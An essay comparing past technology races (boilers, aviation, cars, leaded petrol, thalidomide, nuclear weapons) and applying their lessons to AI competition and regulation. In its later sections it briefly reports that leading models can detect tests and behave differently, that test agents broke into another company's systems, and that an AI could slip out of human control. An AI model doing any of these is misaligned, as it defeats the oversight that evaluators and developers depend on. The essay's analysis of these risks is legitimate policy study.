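Rivalry between American radio stations in the 1920s made listeners miss some programmes. Leaded petrol, which went on sale there in the same decade, probably killed millions of people. Six differences between technologies might explain why the harms differed so much. The table rates eight kinds of harm on each difference, and its last row gives the case that fits each one worst.

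| | When harm appears | Can anyone trace the cause? | Largest single failure | Can people undo it? | Do those responsible pay? | Time to learn between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio interference | At once | Yes | Spoiled programmes | Yes | Partly | Plenty |
| Boiler explosions | At once | Not for decades | Over 1,000 deaths | No | Seldom | Plenty |
| Air crashes | At once | Usually | Hundreds of deaths | No | Often | Plenty |
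| Car crashes | At once | Yes | Usually one or two deaths | No | Drivers more than makers | Plenty |
| Leaded petrol | After decades | Hardly | None stands out | Slowly and in part | No | Plenty, but few clear signals |
| Thalidomide | After months | After four years | Over 10,000 victims | No | Late and in part | About two years |
| Test fallout | After years | The dust, but not the deaths | Spread over many tests | No | No | Plenty |
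| Nuclear war | Within minutes | Yes | Hundreds of millions of deaths | No | Yes | Perhaps none |
| **Fits worst** | Car crashes | Test fallout | Leaded petrol | Air crashes | Early flying | Boiler explosions |

Only radio was benign when judged by total deaths. But boilers, aircraft and cars also did fairly well on risk per mile, which fell a long way while the rivals went on competing.

### Slow and hidden harm

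The delay before a harm became visible best explains how long it continued. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks, and inspectors stopped it after about 105 deaths. Thalidomide's damage took months to become visible, and the drug stayed on sale in West Germany for four years. Lead in small doses takes decades to kill, and leaded petrol was sold for almost a century. The comparison is rough because these products also differed in how many people they reached.

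Arsenic sprays allow a better comparison, because the same group of chemicals did both quick and slow harm. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes how American beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying orchards in the 1870s. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly complied. A magazine warned in 1891 that the sprays might also poison the soil, but farmers kept increasing their use. By the 1920s some orchard soils held over forty times the natural amount of arsenic, and young trees were hard to keep alive. Orchardists needed the bees for pollination, which gave them another reason to act on the quick harm.

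Car crashes are the worst fit for this factor. The crashes were obvious, yet 58 years passed between the first Model T and federal safety standards. People blamed drivers, and campaigners like Ralph Nader had to persuade Congress that car design also mattered.

Tracing a harm can mean finding its maker or its mechanism. Officials linked the polio cases of 1955 to Cutter's vaccine long before anybody knew how live virus had survived in it, and that link was enough to stop the harm. When a boiler burst, the owner was obvious but the mechanism was not. The risk per mile fell anyway, presumably because builders could copy boilers that hadn't burst. Fallout was different because no doctor could attribute a particular cancer to a bomb test. Governments could still measure the radioactive dust, and in 1963 three of them agreed to stop testing in the open air.

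The British scholar David Collingridge thought that problems with a technology are typically discovered late. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in 1980, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is plain, too many people depend on the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* highlights his less famous view that competition can make correction harder, because rivals all improve the same design instead of exploring alternatives. It also describes the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe dominated research on lead.

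*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests Collingridge's dilemma against some forty years of cases and finds it too bleak. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way, since even a revolutionary engine burns fuel and gives off known pollutants. Delay was worst when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, as with smog and the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer. This is a good objection, and it partly applies even to leaded petrol, because everybody already knew that lead was a poison and only the effect of small doses was new. The dilemma therefore describes the long struggle to remove leaded petrol better than the decision to launch it.

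### One big failure or many small ones

Among the civilian cases, the technologies with the biggest single failures have tended to cause fewer deaths overall. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, but airlines have killed far fewer in total than cars or leaded petrol. Most fatal car crashes kill one or two people, and leaded petrol never caused a disaster on the street.

Scattered deaths seldom lead to inquiries and rules the way large accidents do. People also accept more risk when they feel in control. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, research since the 1960s has found that people tolerate voluntary risks about a thousand times as high as involuntary ones.

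Electricity shows the same contrast. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes about 35 early deaths and 4,000 later cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster. It attributes 13,200 deaths to pollution from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone, after tighter controls had nearly halved the number. Both figures are mostly estimates from models, but they would have to be badly wrong for Chernobyl to have caused more deaths.

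Whether people can quickly correct the source of a harm matters more than whether they can undo the harm itself. The second test only separates radio from the other races, which caused deaths. An airline can ground an aircraft the same day and a drug company can recall a batch, whereas lead stays in soil and bones for decades. Air crashes fit the second test badly because the deaths were permanent, but each crash could lead to a repair across the whole fleet.

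In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow focused more on how failures spread than on their size. In a complex system, faults in separate parts can combine in ways that operators don't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each fault sets off the next before anybody can step in. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have major accidents sooner or later, and that extra safeguards can add new kinds of failure. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The two hydrogen bombs that fell on North Carolina in 1961 also fit his argument, because the bomber carrying them was in the air as a precaution against surprise attack.

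But aircraft have both properties too. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, puts them in the same corner of his chart as nuclear weapons accidents and military early-warning systems. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) gives a strong form of the theory, in which a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever safety measures people take. The airlines' thousandfold improvement is hard to reconcile with that. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits backup systems, a limited number of competent operators, and general agreement that strict control is necessary. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic", which seems fair for flying. Perrow could reply that accidents are still inevitable, even if they are rare. An airline can survive a rare accident, but a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people.

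### Who pays and who learns

Personal risk makes people careful only if they know the danger and can resist the prize. Early pilots usually died when they crashed, yet they skipped their checks, and 140 people died in 1912 alone.

Nuclear weapons better fit the pattern that racers show more restraint when they would bear the harm themselves. The same governments tested hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere, where most of the harm fell on other people, but never used one against each other, when they would have suffered severely themselves. Testing and war differ in many other ways, including scale, so fear of harm to themselves can't fully explain the restraint.

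Time between failures is of little use without a way to learn from them. Boilers on American steamboats exploded about seven times a year between 1816 and 1848, yet engineers still argued about the cause. Airlines built a better system for learning from accidents. Issues in Science and Technology describes how investigators spent two years looking for the wreck of an Air France jet that fell into the Atlantic in 2009. Their findings changed pilot training around the world and led Airbus to replace speed sensors across two aircraft families.

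Companies that run driverless taxis have no such duty to learn from each other. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Eight months later a Waymo car that was also trying to pull over hit a metal barrier and pushed it into five parked vehicles.

Airlines also learn from near misses. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) explains that pilots and other staff can report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, and that analysts pool the reports to look for patterns. Nuclear states mostly kept their near misses secret. The account of the Soviet captain who ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo in 1962 took forty years to come out, too late to help anyone who faced a similar decision during the Cold War.

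### Three matched pairs

Car crashes and leaded petrol make a good comparison because they came from the same industry, country and decades. Crash deaths per mile fell by 77 per cent between 1921 and 1966, before any federal safety standards. Over much of the same period, lead spread to about nine-tenths of American petrol. People could see crashes and respond with better roads, brakes and traffic laws, but hardly anyone could see the harm lead was doing.

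However, visible harm did not bring federal rules much sooner. Congress acted on car design in 1966, and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in 1972. The two cases also differ in both how visible the harm was and who suffered it, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations. A careless carmaker might kill its own customers, while the lead poisoned everyone who lived near a busy road.

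Thalidomide comes closer to an experiment. West German and American women could have taken the same drug in the same years, with the same hidden danger. None of the six factors differed between the two countries, so the gap between several thousand West German victims and the handful in the United States is strong evidence that coordination helped. But Frances Kelsey, who used the time the law gave her to hold the drug back, also had an advantage over the Germans. The American application came almost three years after the German launch, so she could learn from what happened to patients in other countries.

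Radio interference and nuclear war both do immediate harm, and in both cases everybody can soon tell where it came from. They differ in the size of a failure and in whether anyone can reverse it. After American radio lost its rules in July 1926, Congress could learn from about seven and a half months of confusion before it passed a new law. Nobody could manage a nuclear arms race by waiting for a failure and learning from it. It would also take about 3,000 years without nuclear war to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

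Morone and Woodhouse make the same point more generally, arguing that trial and error works well if people can bear the errors and learn of them promptly and clearly. A nuclear war would be too destructive to bear, and people did not learn promptly and clearly of the harm from leaded petrol.

### Did the rules follow the disasters?

The next table gives the first rule that effectively bound the rivals in each of the six technologies. For nuclear weapons, that rule was the ban on open-air tests.

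| Technology | Year | Disaster or mass harm first? | Did rivals ask for limits? | What coordination added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1852 | Yes | Some did, others fought them | Probably about two-thirds fewer explosions |
| Radio | 1927 | No | Mostly yes | Clearer channels, mainly in cities at first |
| Aviation | 1926 | Many deaths, but in small crashes | Yes | Hard to separate from better aircraft |
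| Cars | 1966 | Yes | No | Up to 552,000 American lives by 2019 |
| Medicines | 1938 | Yes | No | Protection from thalidomide for most American babies |
| Nuclear weapons | 1963 | Yes | Yes, the rivals wrote the treaty | An end to most fallout, but not to the arms race |

Rules followed a disaster or mass harm in four of the six cases, and rivals clearly wanted limits in three. Aviation is in both groups. Manufacturers asked for the first law, but later reforms came after crashes, including a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people and led to the creation of today's federal regulator. The four cases are weaker evidence than they look that disasters cause rules. Steamboats exploded seven times a year, so any law would have followed an explosion within a few months. The 1938 drug law is more convincing, because the bill had been stuck in Congress for years before the elixir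 killed anyone.

Limits came sooner in the three races where the rivals wanted them. They came seven years after the first regular American radio broadcasts, 18 years after the first atomic bomb and 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. In the other two races, they came 45 years after Robert Fulton's first commercial steamboat and 58 years after the Model T. Five cases can't prove much, and other starting dates would change the numbers.

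Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, offer a theory of when rivals will accept limits. Let $p$ be the chance, in one firm's view, that its rival will be careful. The firm gains $a$ if both are careful, $b$ if only it is, $c$ if only the rival is, and $d$ if neither is. It should be careful if

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

Suppose $a = 3$, $b = 0$, $c = 4$ and $d = 1$. Carelessness is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If customers leave a careless firm when they have a careful alternative, $c$ might fall to 2, and care becomes the better choice once $p$ exceeds 50 per cent. If something also reduces the loss to a firm that is careful alone, so that $b$ rises to 0.5, the threshold drops to 33 per cent.

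The theory explains several cases well. Aircraft makers wanted rules because any barnstormer's crash frightened away customers from all of them. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, a country that kept its promise could have been left disarmed against one that cheated. The test ban was much less risky because each side could detect the other's open-air tests from abroad, and both could keep testing underground.

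Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain so much from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have raised the lowest level of safety a company can get away with. Industry bodies can help if someone can enforce their standards. The American nuclear power industry's own inspectorate has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can punish the power companies. The Manchester boiler association had the same weakness as the chemical programme, since it could not penalise careless owners.

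Competition may even help if minimum safety standards are high enough. In a 2020 report for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Will Hunt found little sign of a race to the bottom in how aviation companies were adopting AI, and some evidence of a slow race to the top.

Askell and colleagues concede a serious weakness in their model, which is that firms may be careless unintentionally. Massengill, for example, didn't know that its solvent was poisonous, so better incentives to cooperate would have saved lives only if they had also led someone to test the elixir. Rivals can also cooperate to resist safety measures, as the main American carmakers allegedly did with pollution controls, and a theory that treats cooperation as the safe choice does little to explain such cases.

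### Coordination, learning, liability or luck?

Learning explains most of the improvement in transport. Deaths from explosions per mile of steamboat travel fell by four-fifths between 1825 and 1852, before the first effective law. The Post Office cut the death rate of its airmail pilots by over 90 per cent without any aviation law. State traffic laws contributed to the fall in road deaths before 1966, so learning doesn't explain all of that decline.

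Coordination mattered most where people learned slowly, or too late to help the victims. Without it, leaded petrol would probably have stayed on sale much longer, thalidomide would have harmed thousands of American babies, and open-air nuclear tests would have continued. Coordination also sped up improvements that were already under way, such as those in steamboat safety.

Liability made the least difference. Steamboat owners often had too little money to pay damages, and the makers of leaded petrol paid almost nothing to the public they harmed. In the vaccine industry, liability may have done harm by driving out manufacturers.

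Luck is harder to assess. Morone and Woodhouse set out to explain why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They expected to find that regulators had bungled, but came to think that deliberate precautions deserved much of the credit. Their best example is research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that this could create new epidemics. Although they were competing for discoveries, they accepted limits before anybody had died. They paused the work, banned the riskiest experiments, required stricter laboratory containment for the rest, and relaxed the rules as tests of the worst cases came out well.

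Nobody knows how much harm those limits prevented, because the danger may never have been real. The research was also unusually easy to control, since public agencies paid for much of it and could withhold the money. Morone and Woodhouse left out military technology, where they thought catastrophe was more likely. In the Cuban missile crisis, luck seems to have mattered at least as much as precautions.

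Bostrom points out that we were also lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make. Enriching uranium and producing plutonium require large factories, so only nine countries have the weapons. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass. If each possible user had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion that year would be about 1 in 110,000 with nine users and over 99.99 per cent with ten million. The number of people who can cause a failure is therefore a seventh factor, although the historical cases provide little evidence about it.

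Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis is that some future technology will make devastation almost certain unless policing and global government become far stronger. He leaves open whether this is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series to support the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. He also fears that planning around extreme and unlikely cases leads to bad policy.

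That is a strong reason not to adopt constant surveillance on the basis of a thought experiment, but it is a weaker reply to the nuclear example, because the difficulty of making a bomb is a fact of physics that nobody in the race chose.

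## What does the record imply for AI?

Like nuclear bombs, the most capable AI models are hard to build, and few organisations can build them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two AI races, one among about five companies and one between the United States and China.

AI companies are in a technology race, because each wins customers and investment by being ahead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

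It is less clear whether the United States and China are racing. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If they are right, Americans who hurry to get there before China may be repeating the mistake of the missile gap. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to call the whole competition an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, but they think it could include an arms race over military AI.

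### Which rules bind the rivals?

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest common limit. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The act also covers American companies that sell in Europe, and losing that market would hurt them. Ferguson's reason for doubting that European rules can get much traction, that Europe has only one real AI company, therefore seems weak. A more serious problem is that the act may not reach models before they go on sale. Some lawyers think its research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models, as The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates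 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

The American government has chosen not to create an equivalent. In a framework of March 2026, which Ferguson quotes, the White House told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release, but they can refuse. The federal centre for AI standards has a budget of 10 million dollars, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a leading AI company earns. A binding California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

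On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". Its terms are internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

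Ferguson quotes four conditions for effective regulation from the political scientist Andy Hall: independent experts assess the companies, companies lose a lot by staying out, most companies take part, and a regulator, insurer or court backs up the experts' judgments. The accord provides for independent audits and covers most of the leading American developers. But companies lose little by staying out, and nobody can punish one that fails its audit, a weakness the Manchester boiler association of 1855 shared.

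The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After the two presidents met in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What it limits | Penalty |
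|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU | Mainly models on the market | Fines or loss of the market |
| California's law | Large developers | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | Fines |
| American reviews before release | Nobody | Nothing, unless a company agrees | None |
| White House accord | Nobody in law, six companies by promise | Weak internal oversight | None |
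| A company's own safety framework | That company, until it rewrites the framework | Whatever the company chooses | Bad publicity |
| US–China talks | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | None |

Older laws fill part of the gap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors have strict rules that apply whether or not a product contains AI. An airline, for example, cannot install an uncertified autopilot, however capable it is. Ferguson says that neither AI race is "in any meaningful sense regulated", but that claim is about building AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about using it. The race to use AI in aircraft or medicine is coordinated, but the race to build and test the most capable models, where a loss of control would begin, is still mostly uncoordinated.

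### Has rivalry made developers less careful?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. More than a thousand people later signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited this decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A company that pauses alone gives up much more when its rivals are only months behind, so competition is a plausible reason for the decision. But a company without rivals might also have dropped a commitment that threatened its revenue.

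In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom "is very real", but he thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and companies competing to hire them have a reason to adopt the safety practices they want. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, he is an interested party, and the method can only spread practices that recruits can see.

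*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the same essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The essay offers better evidence that a racer will give up time for safety. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over a Chinese one.

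The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new model to help build its successors. If it did so throughout a period of very rapid progress, the group expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. This is a larger effect than that of the six-week delay, because the wait applies to every new model instead of one. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay automation of AI research by about two months and automation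 of office work by 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they don't count anything useful that Anthropic's safety staff do with the extra time.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would have to slow down together. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and expects careful development to be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

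Developers disagree about regulation, as steamboat owners did. Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, and that let the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Yet Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, supports a political fund that has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would "stifle innovation". This split matters because limits came sooner in past races where the rivals wanted them.

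Competition law may discourage the companies from slowing down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The carmakers' alleged agreement not to compete on pollution controls shows why courts can't approve such arrangements without scrutiny.

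In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, but a careless monopolist could have made the same mistake. None of this evidence measures how much the race has reduced safety. The training delay may provide a small test of Amodei's theory. The theory will look better if rivals also slow down over the winter, but if they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, the next company will be less willing to wait.

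### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor think races over AI will be "sector specific". A race to sell driverless cars would then resemble earlier transport races, and a race to sell AI for diagnosis would resemble the one over medicines. They don't expect every sector to go well. Social media companies compete by using AI to choose what users see, and TikTok has pushed its rivals to rely on it more. When a driverless car crashes, investigators can usually trace the fault, as they can with aircraft. But researchers still disagree about what harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act, as they were with leaded petrol.

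They also see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by loosening their rules against accidents, because a country that regulates AI badly will mostly hurt its own people. Their example is nuclear power, which never had an arms race and which many countries restricted after accidents. But a country that exports a dangerous product can leave much of the harm to others. Both 737 MAX crashes happened far from the United States, whose regulator had certified the aircraft, and the makers of leaded petrol kept selling it abroad after rich countries had stopped using it.

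The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. AI models develop abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and Thompson thinks this could justify government restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that society should invest in resilience, meaning better defences at every point where an attack could do damage. Tools that find security flaws in software have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to repair their own systems first. This worked for software, although Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could for a time take down major websites. A society can't strengthen its hospitals or its people's immunity as quickly as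 it can repair software.

The deepest disagreement is about catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues aims nobody intended. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative" because its true probability may be zero and research could settle the question. They argue that an AI system would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early.

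That argument relies on tests being informative. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. The engineers who tested the Comet fuselage in a water tank at Farnborough did not face this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it. They could be right, but only if detection improves at least as fast as the models' ability to deceive.

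They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission for anyone using past races as a guide, because the weapons races had the worst record. Ferguson cites press reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude model to help analyse data during its war with Iran in 2026, so civilian and military AI are already hard to separate.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Ferguson compares the present with the years around 1960, when two races reached their most dangerous point. American Mafia families were fighting for control of the drug trade, and the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Cuba. In his comparison, the AI companies correspond to the Mafia families, and no regulator can restrain them.

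The drug comparison is the weaker of the two. Drug dealing was illegal, and dealers could not take their disputes to court. AI companies sign contracts, pay taxes and can lose their licence to operate. Ferguson himself says the American government consciously decided not to regulate them, which is different from being unable to.

The nuclear comparison is more useful. Ferguson likens the American lead in AI to the four years after August 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. If China fears that the United States will use its lead, it may act first, most likely by taking control of trade with Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced computer chips. Rendall and colleagues also warn that two governments could disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win a war, because AI is much harder to count than missiles.

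Ferguson wants the two countries to agree on limits now and to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, much as the 1968 treaty did for nuclear weapons. He thinks being behind gives China good reason to negotiate. The record gives little support for that. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan before it had a bomb, and Ferguson himself notes that it was not ready to limit missiles until it had caught up. If China is only 6 to 12 months behind, though, it may soon feel able to negotiate as an equal.

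Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogies do fit the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, whereas a released model does damage when some of its many users, who can also adapt and improve it, turn it to crime or sabotage.

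Kapoor and Narayanan add that a bomb requires enriched uranium, which governments can guard, while the main techniques for building AI are well known. They think restricting the best models would delay their spread by a few months at most. Ferguson's own evidence fits this, since Anthropic expected others to match Mythos, its powerful model for finding security flaws, within 6 to 18 months. A longer-lasting ban would have to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It might also require a government licence for each new release.

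The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is probably overstated. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Governments could therefore limit who trains the next leading model, even if they can't stop people from copying the last one. How long this remains true depends on how quickly developers find training methods that need fewer chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw one lesson from the contrast between nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and Ferguson draws the opposite one. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power stations are the right comparison for AI accidents. Ferguson observes that the world now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors, and that the bomb came first. The same discovery led to both weapons and reactors, so the technology alone did not determine which one people would race to build.

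### Could people learn from a failure of AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they think the usual way of making technology safe will not work for it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI with bridge-building. Engineers have built thousands of bridges, and generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, which is at least 10,000 times as high. His estimate is a guess, but a government would be very unlikely to open a bridge with that estimated risk of failure.

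They give several examples of inventors who harmed themselves. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and his apprentice later developed better precautions. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the additive he insisted was safe. These examples show that clever people can misjudge a danger to themselves, but not how often they do, because nobody has counted the inventors who came to no harm. Valier's case better illustrates the main argument, because his apprentice survived to learn from the accident, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

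It is therefore crucial whether developers can learn to control stronger AI systems from the failures of weaker ones. Narayanan thinks AI products have to fail in the real world before they can improve, which limits how fast they develop, a view he discusses with the AI researcher Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* If he is right, many small failures should come before a large one. But if developers use each model to help build the next, models can improve without ever being released to customers. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a method that works on a system too weak to resist may not work on one that can resist.

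Opinion among researchers suggests that the worry is not unusual, though it does not settle the matter. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Grace questions whether a developer gains from being first. She compares AI developers to rival cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another city will get the treasure first. None of them knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. If AI resembles cars or electricity, a developer that falls behind can catch up, as *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues. If AI is far more dangerous, the first developer to build it may be the first to be harmed. Grace worries that talk of a race leads people to accept serious harm to others and to give up on persuading their rivals to slow down.

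This is a strong argument against hurrying towards superintelligence, but better models also win companies customers this year. A company can therefore face real competition for sales even if it is mistaken to race for superintelligence, and much of the same research serves both goals.

### Ordinary accidents and loss of control

The factors that separated benign races from tragic ones lead to different conclusions about the two kinds of danger. The table describes loss of control the way people who believe in that danger do.

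| | Ordinary accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| When harm appears | At once in a crash, after years in social media | Possibly only when the system is too capable to stop |
| Can anyone trace the cause? | Usually in transport, seldom in social media | Perhaps to the developer, but not why it happened |
| Largest single failure | Probably hundreds or thousands of deaths | Possibly everyone |
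| Can people correct the source? | Yes, unless anyone can download the model | Perhaps not |
| Do those responsible pay? | Partly, through lawsuits and lost sales | Yes, along with everyone else |
| Time to learn between failures | Plenty | Plenty with weaker systems, perhaps none after the first large failure |
| Who could cause it? | Anybody who makes or uses AI | A few developers today, more as costs fall |

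For ordinary accidents, AI resembles the civilian technologies. Self-driving cars should crash less often per mile even while companies compete, and rules should help. The main danger is a slow harm that researchers can't trace to any product. Companies could profit for decades while causing such a harm, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

Losing control of AI could be as large and final a disaster as a nuclear war, and as hard to see coming as lead poisoning. Governments have always known what a nuclear war would do, but AI developers may not know that their safeguards have failed. Having their own lives at stake is little protection, since early pilots skipped their checks even though the danger to them was obvious.

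Nuclear war is certainly possible, while experts still dispute whether AI could escape human control and do damage on that scale. The limits on recombinant DNA research are a precedent for acting despite such doubt, but public funding agencies backed those limits, whereas private companies pay for most work on the largest AI models.

### Which evidence would change the answer?

Choosing a reference class can change a forecast more than any other step. In the count of eleven races, racing probably caused mass harm in none of the eight civilian cases and two of the three weapons cases. Laplace's rule gives the chance of a further case as

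$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

where $k$ is the number of bad outcomes in $n$ cases. That is 10 per cent for a civilian technology and 60 per cent for a weapon. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to behave like either would say 35 per cent, and someone who gives the weapons a weight of only a fifth would say 20. Three weapons races are far too few for a reliable forecast, and the calculation is about mass harm, not human extinction. But it shows why people who agree on the history can disagree about AI.

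| Position | Past cases it treats as comparable | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Cars, aircraft and medicines, one sector at a time | Fast adoption in high-risk work without rules, or deception that good tests keep missing |
| Ferguson | The drug trade and the nuclear race around 1960 | Binding rules for the companies, or signs that China does not fear the American lead |
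| Gibbons | Nuclear weapons only in part | Developers keeping their strongest models from the public, as governments keep bombs |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | None that allows people to learn from the worst failure | Safety methods that keep working as models become much more capable |
| Grace | Races that did not serve the racers | A leader that gains a lasting advantage and stays in control of its system |

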